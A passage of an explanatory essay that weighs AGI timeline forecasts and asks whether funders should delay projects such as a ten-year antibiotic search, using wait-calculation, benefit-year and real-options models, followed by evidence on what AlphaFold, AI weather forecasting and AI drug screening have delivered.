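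Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model was wrong to treat the reported pace as so improbable. They may well be right, but the report could be wrong instead. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and a pace of 1.3 times would be much less improbable under their model. Outsiders can't check the pace, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

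Other forecasters have recently been too cautious about a much narrower measure. METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The same experts forecast AGI for 2050, and if they were too cautious about the next seven months, they were probably at least somewhat too cautious about the next 24 years. But the benchmark covers only software tasks, which leaves out most of what AGI would have to do.

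### Who makes the forecasts

None of these groups is a neutral sample. People who think AGI is close are more likely to take a job at Anthropic or answer questions about AGI on Metaculus. Employees and chief executives of AI companies also gain if investors expect the technology to become far more valuable soon. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in frontier AI development, and a short timeline makes the pause more urgent.

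None of this makes a forecast wrong. The people with the strongest interest in short timelines also tend to have the best information, and METR's findings suggest that insiders who talked about rapid progress weren't just promoting their own interests. Outsiders should perhaps trust them more about what their systems can do now than about what will happen over the next ten years.

Superforecasters have less at stake and a proven record, but they earned it on geopolitical questions that were settled fairly quickly. Nobody has a record of forecasting a technology like this over several decades, so the superforecasters' 2047 isn't clearly a better guess than the experts' 2050. Those dates are close enough that a funder needn't choose between them. Whether to rely on either date or on a forecast from the AI Futures Project matters far more, and nobody yet has a track record that can settle that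 choice.

Mowshowitz, who follows these debates closely, makes a somewhat less aggressive forecast than the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody had tried to slow AI down. He points out that small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to very different dates, so even someone who fully accepts METR's estimate should forecast a wide range of dates.

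### Whether there is a date to wait for

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think all these forecasts have the wrong target. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no level of capability will bring sudden effects when AI reaches it. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone because everyone could see when it worked and it changed the balance of power immediately. They expect people to disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and its economic effects to take decades, because businesses and institutions must reorganise around a new technology before they benefit much from it, as factories did with electricity.

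If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a board that shelves its antibiotic search "until AGI" is waiting for a date that will bring no particular change. It should ask when a good new antibiotic will reach patients, and how the tools available each year until then could help.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives their view some support. On average, its experts see about a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity, "the technology of the century", but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Evidently most of them expect AI to transform society well before it can do every professional's job.

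The research results of 2026 also suggest that AI capabilities arrive field by field. A general-purpose model disproved Erdős's conjecture although there was no agreement that AGI had arrived, and mathematicians had no reason to wait for one before using the result.

However, the same results fit poorly with the claim that effects take decades, because a proof is useful as soon as somebody has checked it. AI research may be an even harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, since the companies that build the models can use them straight away, and Anthropic apparently has. If AI comes to do most AI research, the acceleration would be much more like a threshold than like the slow spread of electric motors through factories.

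Their argument is therefore most convincing where progress depends on things outside a computer, such as hospitals, regulators and bacterial cultures. Mowshowitz, who expects far more dramatic change than they do, also distinguishes between when an AI gains a capability and when it affects the physical world. For the antibiotic funder, these dates could be many years apart.

### What a funder should look for

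A funder choosing now should first consider the chance that AGI will arrive soon enough to make the project redundant. That chance depends on the project's lead time, the number of years from its start to its first practical benefit. If an AGI's drug again takes six years to reach patients, AGI would have to arrive by 2030 to make the ten-year antibiotic search redundant. The chance of AGI by 2036 matters more for a project whose result people can use at once, such as a database that takes ten years to complete.

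The other thing to look for is the chance of a very long wait, because that is when shelving does the most harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the mid-2026 forecast for general AI on Metaculus give these rough chances, counting the possibility that AGI never comes:

| | AGI by late 2030 | AGI by late 2036 | No AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Well under 20% | Under 20% | About 60% |
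| Metaculus | About 50% | About 75% | Under 25% |

Based on the experts' forecasts, AGI is unlikely to produce an equally good drug before the antibiotic search does, and shelving the search would probably make patients wait decades longer for one. Based on the Metaculus forecasts, there is about an even chance that AGI would produce such a drug by the time the search did. The board might still fund the search in case AGI took longer, but it would have much less reason to pay for a project that needed 20 years.

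A board that can't decide whom to believe might give both forecasts equal weight, setting aside that their definitions differ. The combined median would fall around the end of the 2030s, but the same mixture gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by late 2036, so a ten-year project is less safe than it seems from the median. The mixture also gives at least a 30% chance of no AGI by 2050. Neither group thinks AGI is especially likely to arrive around the median date, so a board that planned for that date would be preparing for one of the less probable outcomes.

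## Calculating when waiting pays

A board with a range of possible dates for AGI still has to use them to decide what to do about the antibiotic search. People in two other fields have worked on a similar problem, because their tools were improving so fast that someone who started later might finish first.

### Slow computers and slow starships

In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues wrote *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper with sound mathematics. They assumed that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months, as Moore's law then implied, and asked whether astronomers with a very long calculation should start it now or wait and buy a faster computer later.

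Suppose the calculation would take N months on a computer bought today. After a wait of s months, the same money buys a computer 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the total time from today until the calculation finishes is

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Each month of waiting adds one month to the first term. It also shortens the second term, at first by N × (ln 2)/18 months, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Waiting therefore helps only if N × (ln 2)/18 is greater than 1, which means

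N > 18/ln 2 ≈ 26 months.

A month's wait cuts the running time by a little under 4%, which saves more than a month only if the calculation would take longer than about 26 months. For a longer calculation that would take N months on today's computer, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months. If the job would take 41 months today, the astronomers should wait about a year. Their new computer will then need 26 months, and they will finish about three months sooner than if they had started at once.

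Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, asked the same question about a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. Travellers might never set out if they expect a faster ship to overtake them, which Kennedy calls an incentive trap, but he found that there is a best time to leave. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his estimate that if speeds grow by 1.4% a year, the travellers should leave in about 635 years, and the trip will then take 145 years.

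Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, restated Kennedy's equations and reported his shortest total time, wait plus travel, as 712 years, although the figures above add up to 780. Heller also derived the general rule that if speed doubles every h years, waiting makes sense only for journeys that would now take longer than h/ln 2 years. This is the same as the astronomers' formula. From the steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 space probe, top speeds doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, waiting makes sense only for trips that would now take more than about 22 years. For a trip that would now take 100 years, the best choice is to wait 33 years before leaving and arrive 55 years from now.

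The threshold is much shorter for AI. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold each year, while the computing power a dollar buys grows by 35%. Together, these trends improve the returns on training about fourfold a year. By the same reasoning, the longest sensible training run is 8.6 months, with a plausible range of 6 to 14, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later.

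Sohl-Dickstein's warning about two-year projects fits this pattern if the work is all computing. At Epoch AI's rates, a researcher with two years of computing ahead should wait almost nine months and would finish six to seven months sooner. But if an antibiotic search needs eight years in the laboratory as well as two years of computing, waiting would shorten only the computing, so it could still save at most about half a year out of ten. The team can avoid the wait by starting the laboratory work now and leaving as much of the computing as possible until the end.

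### What the old calculations assume

The astronomers and the starship travellers gain nothing until the work is finished, so all that matters to them is finishing first. A drug keeps helping people every year after it arrives. Its funder therefore also needs to know how many years of benefit a late start would lose.

Both calculations also assume that progress continues whether or not anyone starts. This was reasonable for a few astronomers, since chip makers had many other customers, but it is less reasonable for a whole field of science. If every microbiologist waited for better AI, nobody would be measuring what molecules do to bacteria, and the better AI would have less data to learn from.

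Progress may also slow down. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the calculation for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law only projects a past trend forward and is bound to break down eventually. Kennedy points out that if growth rates change, an earlier departure may turn out to be better. He was willing to have travellers wait for steady growth, but thought it would be wrong to delay in the hope of a single breakthrough (closing paragraph, quoted by Centauri Dreams). People who want to wait for AGI are hoping for something close to such a breakthrough. The speed of AI progress gives them better evidence than a starship designer would have, but they are still betting on more than a steady trend.

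One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* applies Kennedy's reasoning about starships to AI projects. A starship can't change its engine halfway, but one reader objected that a team already working on an AI project can adopt each new model as it comes out and keep its data and its understanding of the problem. Such a team has much less reason to delay, except on the parts that are expensive to redo, such as training a specialised model from scratch.

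### Counting benefit-years

A simple model can add the missing benefits. Let L be the project's lead time in years. Let T be the number of years until AGI exists, and D the deployment lag, the years between AGI's arrival and the use of its solution to the same problem. Suppose the project gives a benefit of b a year once it is finished, and that AGI's solution, when it comes, is at least as good. The project then adds something only between year L and year T + D, so its total value is

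b × max(0, T + D − L).

The "max" keeps the value from falling below zero, because if AGI's solution reaches patients first, the search has gained nothing but hasn't taken any benefit away from them. (The search's cost comes in later.) If b is 1, the answer is in benefit-years. A benefit-year is one year of whatever good the finished project does.

If an antibiotic search has a lead time of 10 years, its drug reaches patients in year 10. If AGI is certain to arrive in year 14 and its drug has a deployment lag of 2 years, that drug reaches patients in year 16. By then, the search has given patients 6 benefit-years.

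Now suppose the board gives even odds to AGI coming in year 3 or year 25, so the expected date is still year 14. If AGI comes in year 3, its drug arrives in year 5 and the search is worth nothing. If AGI comes in year 25, its drug arrives in year 27 and the search is worth 17 benefit-years. On average, the search is worth 8.5 benefit-years, more than if AGI were certain to come in year 14.

With a deployment lag of 8 years, perhaps because trials are slow, uncertainty about when AGI arrives makes no difference. If AGI is certain to arrive in year 14, the calculation gives 14 + 8 − 10 = 12 benefit-years. An early arrival gives 1 and a late one gives 23, which also average 12.

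| | Lead time 10, lag 2 | Lead time 10, lag 5 | Lead time 10, lag 8 | Lead time 4, lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI certain in year 14 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Even odds of year 3 and year 25 | 8.5 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The difference arises because the search's benefit can't fall below zero. With a lag of 2 years, if AGI comes early, its drug arrives five years before the search's. If that counted as a loss of five benefit-years, the average would be (−5 + 17)/2 = 6, the same as with a certain date. Counting it as zero raises the average by 2.5. With a lag of 8 years, the search finishes first whether AGI comes early or late, so the floor at zero has no effect. A spread of AGI dates adds value only when AGI's solution might reach people before the project's.

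In this model, uncertainty favours acting now, but only for projects that AGI might overtake, and those projects also tend to offer the least benefit. In the table, uncertainty about the date of AGI adds at most 2.5 benefit-years, while lengthening the lag from 2 to 8 years adds 6 when the date is certain and 3.5 when it isn't. A board debating AGI timelines might learn more by asking how long a drug developed by AGI would take to reach patients.

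Shortening the lead time by a year helps as much as lengthening the lag by a year, because the formula depends only on T + D − L. The board has far more control over L than over T or D. It could choose a project that starts from known molecules, or pay for two stages to run at the same time, and count each year saved as an extra benefit-year.

### Discounting the future

So far a benefit in year 27 has counted as much as one in year 11. Many funders would count it for less. Economists usually do this with a discount rate r, so that a benefit t years away has its value multiplied by e^(−rt). For a project that finishes before AGI's solution arrives, the value becomes

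b × (e^(−rL) − e^(−r(T+D)))/r,

and it is zero otherwise. For the ten-year search this gives:

| Discount rate | Lag 2, AGI in year 14 | Lag 2, even odds | Lag 8, AGI in year 14 | Lag 8, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 3% | 4.1 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

With a lag of 2 years, the advantage of uncertainty shrinks as the discount rate rises and disappears at just over 7%. With a lag of 8 years, uncertainty gives no advantage even without discounting, and any discounting makes the search worth less when the date is uncertain. The extra benefit-years in the late case are the most distant, so discounting reduces their value most.

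With discounting, a payoff on an uncertain date is worth more than the same payoff on the average date. At 5% a year, $100 in 16 years is worth about $45 today, but even odds of getting it in year 5 or year 27 are worth about $52. Uncertainty about when AGI would deliver the drug likewise raises the drug's expected value today, so the search adds less.

However, people don't seem to prefer uncertain dates. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) note in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* that anyone who discounts in the standard way should prefer the gamble over dates. In their experiment with real incentives, almost all the subjects violated this prediction. A board that would rather have a reliable date for a new antibiotic than a gamble with the same average date has a common preference, and it shouldn't decide against a project because of the right-hand columns of the table.

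The board may also doubt that it should discount health at all, since a patient in year 27 suffers as much as one in year 11. One better reason for some discounting is that bacteria may have become resistant to the drug by year 27. Even a modest rate of 3% lowers the value of the ten-year search by about a third to almost a half.

### What a day of AGI would be worth

Supporters of building AGI first can argue in the same units. Suppose AGI would provide 1,000 units of benefit a year, as much as 1,000 antibiotics like the one in the example. Getting AGI one day sooner would then be worth 1,000/365, or about 2.7 benefit-years. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in year 3 or year 25, with a lag of 2 years, the whole antibiotic search is worth 8.5 benefit-years, about as much as getting AGI three days sooner.

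This is a real argument, and it isn't enough to reply that three days sounds trivial. If only one search in ten succeeds, a search's expected value is 0.85 benefit-years, and diverting its money and people to AGI would be justified if that brought AGI forward by seven and a half hours. The figure of 1,000 is invented. Someone who expects AGI to end ageing would choose a much higher one, and someone who expects it only to speed up today's research might choose 50.

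But bringing AGI a day closer costs money, and it is hard to say how much. Public estimates that Patel cited in 2025 put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5–6 billion a year. If $6 billion bought a year's progress towards AGI, a day would cost about $16 million. The $60 million that the Novo Nordisk Foundation has committed to CARB-X would then buy a little under four days, worth about 10 benefit-years, which is roughly what the foundation would get if its money led to one successful antibiotic.

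The true price is probably much higher. The estimate leaves out salaries and assumes that an extra dollar does as much good as the average one, although a company presumably runs its most promising experiments first. If Sutskever is right that the field has more companies than ideas, extra money may buy very little. Investors are also eager to fund leading AI companies, so a charity that gave one $60 million might only replace money an investor would have provided, and AGI would arrive no sooner.

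METR (2026) estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, costs $2,500 in human labour. There is no comparable figure for AGI, and a 1% faster training run for a small model can't easily be converted into the number of days sooner that AGI would arrive.

A leading laboratory has a better chance of bringing AGI forward by a day. Suppose it has 2,000 researchers, is ten years from AGI, and is considering a four-year scientific project for 20 of them. With a deployment lag of two years, the project would give 8 benefit-years. If the 20 people worked on AGI instead and were as productive as their average colleague, they would add 80 researcher-years to a task that needs 20,000. AGI would come about two weeks sooner, which would be worth 40 benefit-years.

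On these numbers, the laboratory should drop the project unless the extra researchers would each contribute less than a fifth as much to AGI as the average researcher, or the project's yearly benefit is more than that of five antibiotics. A tool like AlphaFold, which helps with many diseases at once, might well meet that second condition. If a rival is going to reach AGI first anyway, the laboratory could speed up by two weeks without bringing AGI forward.

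So the distraction argument can work for a leading laboratory with an ordinary scientific project, but it is much weaker for a funder whose only way to advance AGI is to donate.

### When it pays to wait for news

The economic theory of real options gives a more general reason to wait, which applies even to a funder who can't affect AGI. The theory treats the chance to make an investment as something like a financial option. The owner can use the option now or keep it, but loses it once they spend the money.

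McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions an investor should wait until a project's benefits are worth twice its cost. Their 1982 working paper gives the example of a canal through the Everglades. If the government doesn't build the canal this year, it can still build it next year, but if it builds the canal and regrets it, the damage is permanent. The government should therefore build the canal only if it expects to do better than break even.

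The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea further, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) calls the value of keeping such a choice open the Dixit-Pindyck option value. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now gives an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises gives $386. Building now is better only if the factory costs less than $642, because the first year's lost sales then outweigh the chance to avoid a mistake.

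The antibiotic board is in a similar position. Suppose again that AGI will come in year 3 or year 25, with a lag of 2 years. The search costs c, measured in the benefit-years the money would achieve elsewhere, and the full amount must be committed at the start. The board can start the search now, or wait three years and start only if AGI hasn't arrived.

| | AGI comes in year 3 | AGI comes in year 25 | Average |
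|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | −c | 17 − c | 8.5 − c |
| Wait three years | 0 | 14 − c | 7 − c/2 |

If the board waits and AGI is late, patients lose 3 benefit-years, which averages to 1.5. The board keeps its money if AGI is early, which saves half the search's cost, c/2, on average. Waiting is therefore better if the search costs more than 3 benefit-years are worth. A board that thought it had to start now or never would pay up to the value of 8.5 benefit-years, so the option to wait greatly lowers the most it should pay.

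This is the best argument for waiting that I know of, because it uses the same uncertainty that seemed to favour starting at once. More generally, let q be the chance that AGI is late and w the number of years until the board finds out. If an early AGI would make the search worthless, waiting pays when

(1 − q) × c > q × w × b.

The left side is the expected saving and the right side is the expected loss to patients. Waiting looks good when the project is expensive, an early AGI is fairly likely, and the answer will come soon. If the chance of an early AGI is only 20%, a three-year wait is worthwhile only if the search costs more than 12 benefit-years, and a search that expensive is barely worth doing at all.

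The board can also pay in stages, as most funders do. Suppose it spreads the cost evenly over the ten years and can stop paying if AGI arrives in year 3. Starting now then costs 0.3c in the early case and c in the late one, an average of 0.65c. Waiting is better only if the search costs more than 10 benefit-years, compared with 3 when the board had to commit everything at once. Paying in stages avoids most of the spending that an early AGI would make unnecessary, without making patients wait.

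### Whether news is really coming

In the example, the board learns a great deal in year 3, because AGI either has arrived or is 22 years away. Real boards may learn much less. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, with an average wait of 14 years, the ten-year search would be worth about 7.9 benefit-years today. If AGI still hadn't arrived three years later, the outlook would be the same, so the search would again be worth about 7.9. A board that would fund the search then should fund it now, because it would learn nothing useful by waiting.

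McDonald and Siegel's 1982 version includes a similar case, in which a project's value may suddenly drop to zero, for example because a competitor brings out a better product. They show that this risk works like a higher interest rate and makes waiting less attractive. The risk lowers the project's value, but if the project is still worth more than it costs, the owner should start soon, while there is something to gain. AGI would be a competitor of this kind, provided that its arrival is equally likely in any year.

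How much a board would learn by waiting therefore depends on how the forecasts spread the probability of AGI over time. Someone who expects AGI either by 2030 or not for decades will know much more in 2030, while someone who thinks it could come in any year of the next forty will have learned little by then. The gap between the aggressive and cautious forecasts of 2026 suggests that the next few years will be more informative than usual, since the aggressive forecasters expect visible results by 2028. But if they miss that deadline, they may just choose a new date, as has happened before, and the board could end up waiting for that one too.

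Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, models firms that don't know how a one-time change in policy will turn out. They stop investing for a while, then take up the projects they postponed. This is sensible when the uncertainty will end. A firm waiting for a tax vote usually knows when the vote is, but AGI has no set arrival date.

In another paper, on projects whose cost is uncertain, Pindyck distinguishes uncertainty about outside prices, which a firm can follow without starting the project, from technical uncertainty, which it can resolve only by doing the work. A board can follow AI progress without spending anything, but it has to pay someone to test a molecule to find out whether it kills resistant bacteria. A cheap test now may save the board from funding an expensive failure later.

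Long lead times also weaken the case for waiting. In the usual models, a firm that gets good news can build and start earning at once. A ten-year drug search can't produce benefits that quickly. If the board waits and then learns that AGI is far away, it has already lost years of benefits that it can't recover. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that more uncertainty always reduces investment in projects that are quick to build. For slow projects, some uncertainty increases investment, and only a lot reduces it. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* shows that if building takes long enough and nobody discounts the future, the best plan is the same under uncertainty as under certainty.

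Even the rule that benefits should be twice the cost depends heavily on how fast the project loses value during the wait. In McDonald and Siegel's 1982 calculations, the rule holds with an interest rate of 2%, moderate uncertainty and a project whose value is not expected to fall. If the value falls by 5% a year, the benefits need to be only 1.2 times the cost. A project competing with AGI loses value quickly when it is delayed. With AGI certain in year 14, the antibiotic search is worth 6 benefit-years if it starts now and 5 if it starts next year, a drop of 17%. At that rate of loss, an investor would have little reason to wait.

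For most scientific projects, a funder should probably start with the cheap, informative steps and postpone the expensive, irreversible ones. Waiting before doing anything makes sense mainly for a large purchase that can't be made in stages, such as a laboratory or a big computer built for one kind of model.

### Knowledge that outlasts the project

In the benefit-year model, a project that AGI overtakes is worth nothing. This undervalues a half-finished search, which leaves behind measurements, methods and trained people. Suppose the first three years of measurements would let an AGI that arrives in year 3 finish its own drug a year sooner. The search would then give one benefit-year even in the early case, and its average value would rise from 8.5 to 9. The search could be worth much more if the AGI also used the measurements to design other drugs.

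In the race to read the human genome, the late starter depended on the early one. As a reader of *The Longest Training Run* pointed out, the public project began in 1990 and in 1998 still expected to need another five years. Craig Venter then started a company to do the job in two with newer technology, and both finished a first draft at about the same time. The newer technology helped Venter's company catch up, but the company also used data that the public project had released, so the first eight years were hardly wasted.

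Ethan Mollick, who writes One Useful Thing, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. He spent years building games to teach business skills, then found that a few prompts to GPT-4 could produce much of what he needed. He repeats "We could have waited" after each example. But he admits that he couldn't have got an AI to build a good game without first learning how to build one, and he calls the loss of such experience a "learning trap". A foundation that funded no antibiotic research until AGI arrived might have nobody left who could judge whether the AGI's molecules were worth testing.

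### If AGI goes badly or never comes

The calculation of what a day is worth assumed that AGI would do only good. Suppose instead there is some chance it kills everyone, and that everything people already have is worth 10,000 units a year. Bringing AGI forward by a day gains 2.7 units if it goes well and loses 27 if it kills everyone. Hastening AGI therefore does more harm than good if the risk is above about 9%. This ignores the fact that hastening AGI leaves less time for safety research, which is central to Bostrom's model and would lower the threshold.

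A catastrophe would also reduce the benefit of the antibiotic search, but by much less. If AGI ended everything in year 14, patients would have had the drug for 4 years instead of 6. If the board had shelved the search to wait for AGI, patients would never have had the drug.

If AGI never comes, T is infinite, and the model gives the project infinite value. More realistically, the drug might help people for 30 years before resistance or a better drug ends its benefits. If there is a 20% chance that AGI never arrives, and the other 80% is split equally between year 3 and year 25, then with a lag of 2 years the search is worth 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 30 = 12.8 benefit-years. Nearly half of that comes from the case without AGI, in which a board that kept waiting would never get an antibiotic.

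## What specialised AI has delivered to science so far

In the benefit-year model, the count starts on the day a project first helps somebody, so the model depends on the assumption that projects built on today's AI eventually help people. Developers tend to report other measures, such as the number of proteins or crystals a system has predicted. A prediction has no effect until a scientist uses it, and patients or farmers may not benefit for years after that, if ever.

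People on every side of this debate cite AlphaFold, and economists have measured some of its effects.

### How AlphaFold works

Biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply from DNA, but its folded shape is much harder to find. In the most common method, they grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out its shape from the pattern the X-rays make. Public databases hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences, but laboratories have found the shapes of fewer than one in a thousand (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

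In principle, a computer could simulate the forces between a protein's atoms, but this takes too much computing power even for medium-sized proteins. AlphaFold relies mainly on clues from evolution instead. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 does this.

The system first collects similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up. If the 40th and 90th amino acids tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change to one would spoil the fit unless the other changed to match.

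A neural network then works on two tables. One holds the lined-up sequences, and the other records, for each pair of amino acids, what the network has inferred about their relative positions. The network repeatedly uses each table to update the other. It also compares amino acids in groups of three, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart.

The last part of the network turns these tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece, starts with them all at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. The result goes back through the network several times for refinement. AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score, so biologists know which parts of the structure to trust.

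AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 laboratory structures, which covered around 100,000 different proteins. To add to this training data, DeepMind used a trained version to predict shapes for about 350,000 further sequences. It then trained a new version on the laboratory structures and the predictions with high confidence scores.

Every two years, the CASP contest tests systems that predict protein structures on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. Its main score runs up to 100, and its judges have long treated 90 as being as accurate as an experiment. Up to 2016, the winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the runner-up.

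AlphaFold still makes mistakes. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 laboratory structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes with a drug attached.

### What scientists did with the predictions

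DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put 365,000 predicted protein structures in an online database in July 2021, and more than 200 million a year later. Kohli writes that over three million scientists in 190 countries have used the database. That figure may include people who looked up a single protein once. In November 2024, Griffin and colleagues reported that two million users had viewed over 7 million structures, so probably nobody had viewed most of the structures in the database.

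Hill and Stein tested whether AlphaFold's predictions changed what scientists did by comparing research on proteins whose structures laboratories had already determined with research on those they had not. A prediction added little for the first group, but it gave biologists studying the second a structure to work with. Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups grew between 2017 and 2024, using 546,646 well-catalogued proteins, only about 8% of which had a laboratory structure. They excluded papers on the structures themselves to measure the effect on the rest of biology.

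The solved proteins already had at least nine times as many papers each as the unsolved ones, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers. For example, if research had grown by 10% on solved proteins and 32% on unsolved ones, the relative gain would be 1.32/1.10 − 1, or 20%. The actual gain over the years after the release was 16–25%, depending on how they counted papers that covered more than one protein. It reached 35–40% by 2024. Before the release, research on the two groups had grown at about the same rate.

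This is fairly good evidence that AlphaFold caused the change, particularly as papers on the unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often. However, the gain is relative, so some of it could come from biologists who moved from well-known proteins to obscure ones, which would make research broader but not much larger. The estimate also drops to 7–17% if a protein counts as solved whenever a laboratory has solved a loosely similar one.

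Hill and Stein give the example of Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies how sperm and eggs fuse. Her team knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold supplied the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The team then suspected that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and experiments supported the idea. Without AlphaFold, the team might have waited years for another laboratory to solve the structure.

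Laboratories still solve protein structures themselves. Hill and Stein found that laboratories deposited at least as many structures after AlphaFold's release as before, and that most of the recent ones came from data collected after the release. Structural biologists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, but AlphaFold also makes that work easier. To interpret X-ray data, they usually start from the known structure of a similar protein, and if there isn't one, they can now start from a prediction. By early 2024, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time when they used this method on proteins with no solved relative.

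Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit 45–49% more laboratory structures but publish only 2.5% more papers. AlphaFold may well account for part of this, but productive laboratories may also have been quicker to adopt it, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that their method can't establish causation. Hill and Stein found little or no rise in the total number of structures.

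### Little sign of new medicines yet

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so an early step in finding a drug is to test which molecules bind to a chosen protein. Hill and Stein counted these tests in a public database and found no increase for the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold had revealed. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many of their tests private, so Hill and Stein could have missed a modest effect.

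Hill and Stein doubt the explanation is that biologists had already solved the shapes of nearly all the proteins worth targeting, because a US government programme estimates that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those. They suspect that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough. Before a company pays for binding tests, researchers have to show what the protein does and how it contributes to a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals. That work seems to be under way, since by 2024 research on how proteins relate to disease had shifted strongly towards the previously unsolved ones.

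Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles are about twice as likely to cite papers that build on AlphaFold 2 as to cite ordinary structural biology papers. But they found no such gain across all the publications of the researchers who built on AlphaFold 2. By March 2025, they could link only 267 clinical publications directly to AlphaFold 2, compared with nearly 41,000 papers of all kinds.

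AlphaFold has clearly helped biologists, but these studies can't show that it has made any patient healthier. Hassabis told Abram that some of the drugs it helped to develop are now in trials, but they may still fail.

### Weather forecasts

To make a conventional weather forecast, a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and solves physical equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. The equations are approximate, and solving them takes a lot of computing power.

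Learned models such as GraphCast use patterns in past weather records instead of solving the equations. GraphCast predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. It then uses that prediction as input for the next one, and 40 such steps produce a ten-day forecast. Training takes a lot of computing power, but each forecast takes about a minute on a single specialised chip.

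According to Griffin and colleagues, DeepMind's 2023 system was faster and more accurate than traditional weather models. They also explain why accuracy is hard to measure. A model that predicts a storm slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for predicting a storm where none came and once for missing the actual storm. It can score better by predicting vague rain over a large area, which is less useful to anyone who might need to evacuate. DeepMind's team therefore used more than 1,300 measures and also tested how well the model predicted cyclone tracks.

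Weather agencies adopted AI forecasting quickly. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. It reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December with a model that needs 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional equivalent. NOAA said the first version predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better but their strength worse, so forecasters still had good reason to run both models.

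The clearest attempt to use these forecasts to help poor people was in India in 2025, when the agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based predictions of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who sow too early can lose their seed if the rain stops, while sowing too late shortens their growing season.

Sending a message to 38 million people doesn't necessarily improve their harvests. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig et al., 2024) provides the best evidence that such messages help, from an earlier experiment in the Indian state of Telangana. Farmers who received a monsoon forecast changed how much land they planted, depending on whether the news was better or worse than they expected. That forecast didn't come from a deep learning model, but farmers presumably care more about whether a forecast is right than how it was made.

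### Drugs, from rentosertib to the failures

AI has had some striking early successes with antibiotics. Kohli describes how Regina Barzilay's team at MIT used deep learning in 2019 to search a library of molecules, and within hours found that an abandoned diabetes drug, which they named halicin, killed resistant bacteria. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, mention another AI-screened candidate, aimed at *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a particularly troublesome species. These results are encouraging, but a molecule that kills bacteria in a dish is still a long way from being a medicine. Griffin and colleagues add that there is often too little market incentive to develop new antibiotics, which a better model can't change.

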